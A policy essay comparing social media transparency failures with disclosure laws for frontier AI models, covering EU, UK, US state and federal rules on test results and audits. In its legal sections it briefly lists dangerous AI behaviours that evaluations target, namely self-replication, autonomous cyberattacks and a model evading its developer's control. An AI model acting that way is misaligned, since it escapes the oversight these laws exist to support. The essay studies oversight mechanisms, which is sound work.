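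Sources disagree on when Mercury took place. The National puts the project in 2020, while After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* puts it in 2019. After Babel is a newsletter by Haidt and his collaborators, who have catalogued 31 internal Meta studies from 2018 to 2024, all made public only through whistleblowers or litigation. They read the studies as proof that social media is unsafe for children. The catalogue can't settle that question, because leakers and plaintiffs look for damaging documents and have little reason to publish reassuring ones. A company's own selection would be biased in the opposite direction.

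### How outside researchers lost access

University researchers could have checked some of these findings if they had been able to study the platforms directly, but companies had reason to be cautious about giving them access. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018, an academic's app had collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, and a political consultancy had used the data to target voters.

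In April 2018 Facebook announced Social Science One, a partnership with academics. The company would supply data under strict privacy protection, and scientists could publish without its approval. Negotiations over privacy delayed the main dataset, which covered about 38 million web links that people had shared, until February 2020. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the dataset omitted roughly half of its American users, those whose behaviour gave no clear sign of their political views. Researchers studying political polarisation had therefore been working without many of the least political people. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, found the error by comparing the dataset with a separate report that Facebook had published that summer, which was all he had to check it against.

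A month earlier, Facebook had disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements. Volunteers for the study had installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw. Facebook cited its privacy obligations to the Federal Trade Commission, but a commission official wrote that those obligations did not require the company to stop such research.

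Twitter had been the most open of the large platforms. From 2021, approved academics could download up to 10 million posts a month free through its programming interface, which lets outside software request data. In February 2023 the company announced that it would end free access. The new basic package cost $100 a month and allowed 10,000 posts, a thousandth of the academic allowance. Packages large enough for serious research reportedly started at $42,000 a month. In a survey that autumn by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, scholars reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies of the platform.

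CrowdTangle, which Facebook had bought in 2016, let journalists and researchers see which public posts were spreading fastest on Facebook and Instagram. Meta closed it on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is better in some respects because it also covers comments and view counts, and an academic planning a long study might prefer it. But researchers have to apply for access, and most news organisations don't qualify, so the closure left many local reporters without a tool for following rumours on election night.

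The companies gave all this access voluntarily and could withdraw it without giving a reason. It covered mainly what users posted. Even when they were most open, the companies did not let outsiders see the results of internal experiments such as Project Daisy.

### Laws that compel access

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, turned access into a legal right. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it creates three routes to their data. Regulators can demand whatever they need to check that a company is complying with the law, and can require it to explain how its algorithms work. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, can study data that is already public on the platform. The third route leads to data that the company holds privately:

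1. A researcher attached to a research organisation applies to a national regulator. The project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to minors or to elections, or the measures that a platform takes against them.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed who funds the work, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge.
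3. If it approves, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data by a set date.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides.

Since the regulator makes the request, the company no longer chooses who may study it. The Commission's detailed rules give the results of tests on new features as an example of what researchers may request, which would cover something like Daisy. But those rules took effect only on 29 October 2025, three years after the Act was adopted and six years after Facebook's researchers presented their findings on teenagers. Researchers also can't easily request the results of an experiment they have never heard of.

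Enforcement has been slow as well. The duty to open public data has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. The Commission began investigating X that December and fined it €120 million two years later, partly because X had barred eligible researchers from collecting public data and put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered misleading verification badges and a poor archive of advertisements. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data.

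Britain gave the powers mainly to its regulator, Ofcom. Under the Online Safety Act of October 2023, Ofcom can require a company to hand over information, carry out a test and report the result, or pay for a report by an outside expert. It can also interview staff and inspect premises. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and senior managers can be prosecuted.

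Under the Act, coroners can now ask Ofcom to obtain information from a platform about what a person who died had seen online. This provision grew out of the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who killed herself in November 2017. Her family spent years trying to find out what she had seen online. The inquest in September 2022 heard that she had saved, liked or shared 2,100 Instagram posts about depression, self-harm or suicide in her last six months, and the coroner concluded that online material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

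Companies may give regulators inaccurate information even when the law requires them to answer. In July 2024 Ofcom fined TikTok £1.875 million, under a law older than the Online Safety Act, for giving the regulator inaccurate figures on how many families used TikTok's parental controls. Independent researchers could have checked such figures, but the Act gave them no right of access to company data. In June 2025 Parliament gave ministers the power to create that right by regulation.

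### The American trials of 2026

Congress passed no equivalent law, so in the United States companies have been forced to disclose information mainly through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side can demand the other's documents. Discovery informs the public slowly, because someone must first suffer harm, sue and defeat the company's attempts to have the case dismissed. Federal law also protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have tried suing over design instead, such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically.

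Juries returned the first verdicts on consecutive days in March 2026. One in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about the safety of its platforms for children. The other, in Los Angeles, found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said she had become addicted as a child. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Google said it would appeal too. Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and can't be linked to a single app.

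The award was tiny for companies of this size, but more than 3,300 similar cases were pending in California's courts and another 2,400 in federal court, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*. The judge held that jurors had substantial evidence that Instagram's design caused harm regardless of what the plaintiff saw there. If higher courts disagree, many of the other cases may fail.

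In August the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to take measures to protect young users and to pay a further $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million, as Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reported. The total is roughly six days' profit for Meta, which made about $60 billion in 2025. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), which gave that profit figure, reported that investors seemed untroubled by the judgments. Meta had already said it would appeal against the jury's verdict.

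The same month, Meta settled with nearly all the other states, which ended a trial over teenage addiction before a verdict. It agreed to strengthen its protections for children and pay $18 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) puts the settlement at $17.1 billion, including $459.2 million for claims over Cambridge Analytica. Either figure exceeds three months of Meta's profit.

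New Mexico stayed out of the settlement and took a separate case over privacy to trial. In September a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law more than 43 million times, and in October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion. According to Larson, Mekelburg and Fearn in *Meta's $25 bn penalty marks a massive win*, the verdict rested on dozens of public statements by Meta and its executives about hate speech and users' data. Meta says the state never proved that the statements misled anyone, and plans to appeal.

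Both of New Mexico's cases depended on what Meta had told the public. Consumer protection law of this kind punishes a company that says its product is safe when its own research suggests otherwise. It puts much less pressure on a company that says nothing, and may even lead other companies to say less or do less research. The European and British laws address this by letting outsiders demand data that a company hasn't disclosed.

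## Whether the social media comparison holds for AI

Supporters of compelled disclosure argue that legislators acted late on social media because they couldn't see what the companies knew. AI developers hold the same kind of private evidence, supporters say, so governments should secure access to it now, before any harm becomes widespread.

Few people spell out the whole argument. Kyle came close in 2024, when he tied his pledge on test data to Parliament's slow response to social media. American politicians more often make only the point about timing. According to Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media*, Richard Blumenthal said at a Senate hearing in May 2023 that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should act on AI before the risks became real. Communications of the ACM reported that he wanted transparency, accountability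 and limits on use, so disclosure was only part of his plan.

Campaigners with little else in common have compared AI to social media. Center for AI Policy's *Congress Should Not Repeat Social Media Mistakes in an AI World* uses the comparison to call for federal legislation. Concerned Women for America's *History Doesn’t Repeat, But It Often Rhymes* uses it to oppose a federal block on state AI laws, arguing that the country had already put innovation ahead of children's safety once. OPB (2026) reported that an Oregon senator who spoke of "missing the boat" on social media was worried about mental health and young people's access to AI. Most of these people could be satisfied by a law that doesn't require developers to disclose safety test results.

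Scholars have made a more specific version of the comparison. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) proposes carrying over tools such as researcher access, independent oversight and mandatory audits like those in the EU's Digital Services Act. An article in Tech Policy Press likewise suggests adapting American bills on transparency and researcher access to cover generative AI. This version depends only on the tools working as well on AI, regardless of why legislators were late.

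### Where the cases match and where they differ

The AI and social media industries are alike in some important ways. Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier developers have "the most holistic information" about their models' risks, much as Facebook did about Instagram's. Companies in both industries compete for users and investors, which gives them reason to keep bad news quiet. AI has also spread at least as fast. Facebook, founded in 2004, had a billion monthly users by 2012, according to ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (2025). OpenAI says ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users less than three years after its launch.

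A developer can test an AI model before anyone outside the company uses it. Nobody could have measured Instagram's effect on teenage girls in a laboratory in 2010, because the effects of a social network depend on what millions of people post and how others react. A disclosure law for social media could have revealed harm earlier, but only once it was happening, whereas a law for AI could provide a warning before the harm. This difference weakens the analogy but strengthens the case for disclosure. The analogy is closer for harms that appear only with use, such as a teenager's emotional dependence on a chatbot, and officials would learn much less about those from tests before release.

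AI developers have also published findings that a company trying only to reassure the public would have left out. Bommasani and colleagues quote several from 2025. OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyber attacks. Anthropic warned in February that its next model might need stronger safeguards, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Facebook published nothing comparable about Instagram in 2019. Governments also test some AI models themselves, so the claim that they lack visibility is only partly true of AI. However, developers could withdraw that access, as Twitter did with researchers.

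The largest difference is the kind of harm. A briefing paper for the California State Assembly called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, but possibly catastrophic. The harms of social media are mostly small and spread over many people, so they can be detected with enough data. Few users would notice an effect as small as the 0.06 standard deviation improvement from leaving Facebook, but a simple experiment with about 4,400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

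Usage records can't reveal the risk of a rare catastrophe in the same way. If a model had a 1% chance each year of enabling a disaster, ten years without one would still be 90% likely (0.99¹⁰), so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. Officials would have to rely on pre-release tests and reports of near misses, which makes access to both more valuable.

### Could legislators not see, or could they not agree?

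The order of events casts doubt on the claim that legislators were late mainly because they lacked evidence. The British government published its plan for an online safety law in April 2019, and the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, both before Haugen's leak. Congress has had the leaked documents since the autumn of 2021 and has still passed no comparable law.

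Disagreement explains the American delay in regulating social media better than a lack of company research does. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the disputes over online speech as unresolved. ITIF, another think tank, points to privacy, where Congress has been stuck on whether individuals may sue, whether federal law should override state laws, and whether companies must ask for consent first. No internal study at Facebook could settle any of those questions. Concerned Women for America noted in late 2025 that only one of a long list of proposals to protect children online, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, had passed both chambers. The newsletter Wake Up To Politics described Congress as happy to let the courts take the lead.

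The courts did use the evidence. Juries in the March 2026 trials saw internal documents among other evidence, according to After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*. Juries and state attorneys general could already act under existing laws, and the documents helped them do so. If developers had to send AI test results to an agency with no powers, officials could learn more without acting on it, as happened in Congress after 2021.

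There may be more will to act on AI than on social media. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts share core priorities, and that legislators are drawing on them for a possible federal bill. A law about hacking and biological tests also avoids the question of which opinions a company should remove, which *Four Lessons* expects to break up any bipartisan agreement on AI.

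### Would early rules have been worth having?

ITIF draws the opposite lesson from social media. It argues that nobody could have written good rules 20 years ago, because people still disagree about what a better online world would look like. Some want platforms to remove more controversial material, while others want them to remove less. Banning children might protect them from harm but cut them off from friends and communities. ITIF also cites well-meant rules that backfired, such as a law against online sex trafficking that put sex workers in danger and measures to save local journalism that reduced access to news. It expects premature AI rules to carry a massive economic cost while China gains ground.

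ITIF's argument is persuasive about rules on content, because a law written for MySpace in 2006 would probably have fitted TikTok badly. Like Sunak's case for waiting, it is weaker against a duty to disclose, because governments may need the companies' evidence to identify the specific harms that ITIF wants them to start with. The claim that light regulation helped the platforms grow is hard to test, since the same platforms didn't develop under stricter rules in any country. Even if it did help, a duty to report internal research would not necessarily have stopped their growth.

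ITIF is right, though, that companies also learn from their mistakes without being told to. For example, Facebook chose to change its news feed in 2020, which unexpectedly complicated the most ambitious attempt to study the platform from inside.

### When Meta opened its data

Before the 2020 presidential election, Meta (then called Facebook) agreed to run experiments on its users with 17 academics. The terms gave the academics about as much independence as most reformers have asked for. Meta could reject a proposed study only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The academics took no payment, registered their plans before seeing the data, and had the final say on analysis and wording. Meta could not block publication.

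In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested whether feed ranking polarises people. For three months from 24 September 2020, randomly chosen users saw the newest posts first, while the others kept Meta's algorithmic feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content they saw rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in users' views on issues or in affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

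Other experiments in the project gave similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users and cut content from politically like-minded sources to 36.2% of what some of them saw, compared with 53.7% for the rest. None of eight measures of attitude changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found no detectable effect from removing political advertisements for six weeks.

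Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the research showed that the company's algorithms had "no detectable impact on polarisation, political attitudes or beliefs", according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. A three-month experiment on people who had already used the algorithm for years is too limited to support that claim. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

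In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, outside researchers Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out a different problem. Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to push down news from untrustworthy sources, so the normal feed used as the comparison changed during the experiment. Guess and colleagues had not reported the changes.

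Bagchi and colleagues used the dataset of shared links that Facebook had given to academics and found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% while the emergency changes may have been in force. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the study, the ordinary algorithm would have shown only about 22% less (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). This calculation is rough because the experiment began nearly six weeks before the election and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The criticism bears less directly on polarisation, but it means the study compared the chronological feed partly with an unusually strict algorithm.

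Guess and colleagues replied that their results had always been about the ranking in use at the time and that their main conclusions stood. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Wagner told the editor of Science, which had published the study, that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the research team had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming.

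Researchers have since made a new finding without a platform's help. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of X to keep to either its algorithmic or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Some of the 4,965 who finished had to switch feeds. Switching away from the algorithmic feed made no difference to people's politics, as in Meta's study, but switching to it did. For example, those who switched to it became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

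Meta's experiment only switched the algorithm off, so it would have missed an effect of this kind. The X result, however, rests on about 1,200 people who began with the chronological feed, and X may differ from Facebook. On X, neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected affective polarisation, which fits what Guess and colleagues found. But *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that reorders posts on X, and moving hostile partisan posts up or down did affect polarisation.

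The AI equivalent of Meta's emergency changes would be a developer's changes to a model's safeguards halfway through a trial. An AI trial is easier to repeat, because the developer can save an exact copy of the model for testers, whereas Facebook's feed of November 2020 no longer exists. But the safeguards and instructions around a model can change from day to day, so a useful disclosure would have to state which version the testers had and what changed while they worked.

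### What the data haven't settled about teenagers

Researchers know far more about teenagers and social media than they did when Instagram launched, but they still disagree about its effect on mental health. In the World Happiness Report (2026), Haidt and Zach Rausch argue that social media contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness among adolescents in many Western countries. Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, see only a weak link between time spent on social media and anxiety or depression.

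The same result can make the link between social media and depression look weak or strong, depending on the hours of use considered. *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe*, published by After Babel, cites a 2022 study in which each extra hour of daily use was associated with 13% higher odds of depressive symptoms. Suppose 10% of teenagers who don't use social media have such symptoms. At one hour a day the rate would be about 11%, which sounds like a weak link. At five hours, which After Babel describes as ordinary use, it would be about 17%. Neither figure shows that social media is the cause, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

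More evidence doesn't always produce agreement, partly because people choose different evidence. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent reports on the subject that reached different conclusions, and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped. Averages also hide differences between teenagers and between platforms. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, describes a study that questioned 479 Dutch teenagers daily for 100 days. Heavier use was associated with generally worse outcomes for almost 60% of them, and with a mixture of better and worse outcomes for 13.6%. Worse outcomes tended to accompany use of TikTok and YouTube, but not WhatsApp or Snapchat.

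Secrecy has made the argument more bitter. The psychologist Candice Odgers thinks the alarm over social media goes well beyond the data. In October 2026, in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation* (Odgers, 2026), she denied that Meta had paid her to criticise Haidt. She was responding to a newspaper article that she said had suggested it. Open company data would have given readers a better basis for judging her than her funding, though it would not have proved her right.

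After Babel separates whether social media is safe for teenagers now from whether it caused the decline in their mental health after 2010. Platform data could help a great deal with the question of current safety, because companies can run experiments on their own features. It can help much less with the historical question, because no one can test how teenagers would have fared in the 2010s without Instagram.

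Governments have acted before these questions were answered. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. None of the studies described here supports a minimum age of 16 over 15 or 17. Australian legislators chose it by weighing the possible harm against what teenagers would lose. Legislators would have to make the same kind of choice about how often a model can succeed in a cyber attack before a company is barred from selling it.

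The comparison therefore gives fairly strong support to a duty to disclose, but almost no support to any particular limit on risk. It is most useful as a guide to what disclosure should include. Bagchi and colleagues could question the Meta study only because they had a separate source of data, which Facebook has not updated since 2022. If a law gave officials only the developers' own results, officials would have no separate data to check them against and would be limited to the questions the developers had thought to ask.

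## What disclosure laws and bills require

California, New York and Illinois, the three American states with laws on frontier models, require developers to write and publish a summary of their own test results, but don't require them to give state officials the full results. The European Union requires more, as did a presidential order that lasted less than 15 months.

### The 2023 executive order

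President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under the Defense Production Act, it instructed the Commerce Department to collect information from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model". Until officials set a technical definition, the term covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

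Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behaviour. NIST was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

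The order required developers to disclose test results but didn't specify whether officials wanted raw logs or an internal report. The information went to the government, not the public, and the Defense Production Act restricts the release of confidential business information. Anyone who wilfully refused risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A statute would have been harder to undo. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations remained in use after the revocation because state legislators adopted it.

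### California: published summaries

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the same law. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

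A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. Any frontier developer's report must give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this information meets the reporting requirement.

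The statute therefore compels summaries of test results and leaves the length and detail to the developer. It also applies only to catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
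- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition can cover a model that attacks a network by itself but may not cover one that helps a human hacker at every step, even if the damage is the same.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. Some law firms describe this duty loosely. Goodwin writes that developers must "share their catastrophic risk assessments", and ZwillGen (2025) writes that they must report them to the state. The statute requires only a summary, and only of assessments that cover the developer's internal use.

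Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as they safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years. The state has no automatic right to see it, although the attorney general might obtain it in an investigation.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A developer can incur the penalty by breaking its own framework or by making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but the company still chooses what to promise. Legislators acknowledged this reliance on companies in the statute's findings, which Emerging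 Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York soon enacted a similar law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with California's text. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

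Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) finds that New York and California now share a set of duties, including frameworks and public reporting. New York is stricter in a few respects. Developers there have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law.

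Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 7 July 2026. The act copies most of California's definitions and New York's 72-hour deadline, and adds an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent audit requirement in California or New York.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register then, but the framework and the audit become compulsory a year later. The transparency report has no separate starting date, so it seems to be due for models released from January 2027. In 2027, a large developer could argue that it has little to summarise, because the report covers assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require.

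The audit checks whether the company has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and reports. Auditors must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, but they don't have to test a model themselves. They can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the company may make them read on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

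Illinois law requires a developer to publish a summary and a redacted version of its audit report within 30 days of receiving the report, and to send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials who ask for access to the report are still entitled only to a version "with redactions". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) correctly says that officials get a redacted copy, whereas Cooley writes that the developer must provide them with "the audit report".

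Part of the confusion may come from another section, which exempts "any unredacted version" of the audit that officials hold from public records requests. Legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain a full copy, perhaps from a cooperative developer or during a lawsuit, but the law gives them no routine way to get one. An auditor could read a damaging log that state officials never see. If the developer redacted the auditor's account of that log as a trade secret, officials would have to judge the redaction from the developer's own explanation.

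### The European rules

The EU's AI Act gives officials stronger powers and sets its threshold at a tenth of the American figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's AI Office can therefore learn about a model during training.

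Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate their models using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They must describe how they evaluated the model, "including evaluation results", in technical documentation and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. The Office can ask for further information and, if that isn't enough, evaluate the model itself.

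A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

Signatories promise to send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, though they can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. The report has to include:

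- the reasons for going ahead with the release;
- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with an account of how staff ran and scored each test;
- how testers tried to bring out the model's full ability;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The samples let officials read some of the underlying record themselves, which none of the state laws allows. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public may get a summary, but only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

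These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but developers don't need its approval before release.

| Law | Who is covered | What it compels about tests | Who receives it | Incident reports | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
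|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Red-team results | Federal government | None | None | $10,000 and a year in prison |
| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on developers above $500 million in revenue | Summaries of results | The public; the state also gets summaries on internal use | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
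| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California | Summaries of results | As in California | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027, with framework and audit from January 2028) | As in California | Summaries of results | As in California, plus a redacted audit report for both | 72 hours | Annual compliance audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
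| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (August 2025, enforceable from August 2026) | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Detailed results and sample runs from signatories; documentation on request from others | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

Like the EU, all three states have shorter deadlines for some emergencies. California and Illinois require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

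### One model on its release day

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a model in California and the EU on the same day in March 2027. The company has signed the Code of Practice. In the network test described earlier, the model reached the database in two of 20 attempts and came close in six. Another eight attempts stalled around step four, and four crashed.

In California, officials can read the public transparency report on the company's website. The report might give "an average of about five steps out of ten". An enforcement lawyer could call that misleading because it leaves out two complete successes, and the company could reply that the average is accurate and was published in good faith. The lawyer would need to know about the successes to bring the case.

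The Office of Emergency Services also holds the company's latest summary of risks from internal use, which may be nearly three months old and may predate the test. The law did not require anyone to tell the office about the release in advance.

The EU's AI Office has known about the model since training, when the model crossed the EU's threshold, and should hold the Model Report by release day. The report gives the success rate, the scoring method, the tools the model had and at least five of the 20 runs. If the company draws exactly five at random, the chance of including at least one of the two successes is 1 − (15 × 14)/(20 × 19), or about 45%, and the chance of including at least one of the four crashed runs is about 72%. The Code also requires companies to include any run that materially affects how officials would understand the risk. This requirement should cover both successes, but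 the company decides which runs qualify.

The European officials could spot a scoring mistake or ask why six attempts failed so late if they had time to read the report, but they might not receive it until the morning of the release. If the company had not signed the Code, they might have little more than its notification and need to ask for the rest.

California could seek $1 million for a misleading report, while the EU could fine this company up to $60 million (3% of $2 billion).

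### The FRONTIER Act

No federal statute replaced Biden's order. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four other sponsors, two from each party, and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require that some American officials receive the information developers redact.

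The bill keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but defines large developers mainly by what they spend. A developer counts as large only if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover heavily funded companies with few customers, which the state laws partly miss. The bill sets a higher tier, with extra duties, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

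A developer would have to publish information on "each assessment" of catastrophic risk under its framework, and the results of each, before or when it released a model. That wording makes it harder to report only some of the tests. But the next paragraph of the text calls the same material "summaries", so companies could still argue that brief accounts are enough. They could also postpone publication if they released the model in confidence for security reasons, provided they sent the report to the government.

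Under the bill, a developer that redacted a published report would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill is inconsistent about the annual compliance audit. Its general rule on redactions seems to entitle the Under Secretary to the complete audit report, but its section on audits twice provides for a redacted one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions only the redacted report. Unless Congress corrects this inconsistency, a developer could repeat the Illinois dispute at the federal level.

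Developers in the highest tier would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. It would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate as well as whether the company had followed its framework, a broader job than an auditor's. At least every six months, it would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not suppress a bad finding. On request, officials could then obtain the unredacted report and "supporting materials", which might include the logs of the network test.

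This duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an organisation with room for a client, so the shortage of qualified evaluators could delay it. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct. Immunity may persuade organisations to take on the work, but it removes one reason to do it carefully, leaving the possible loss of their licence as the main one.

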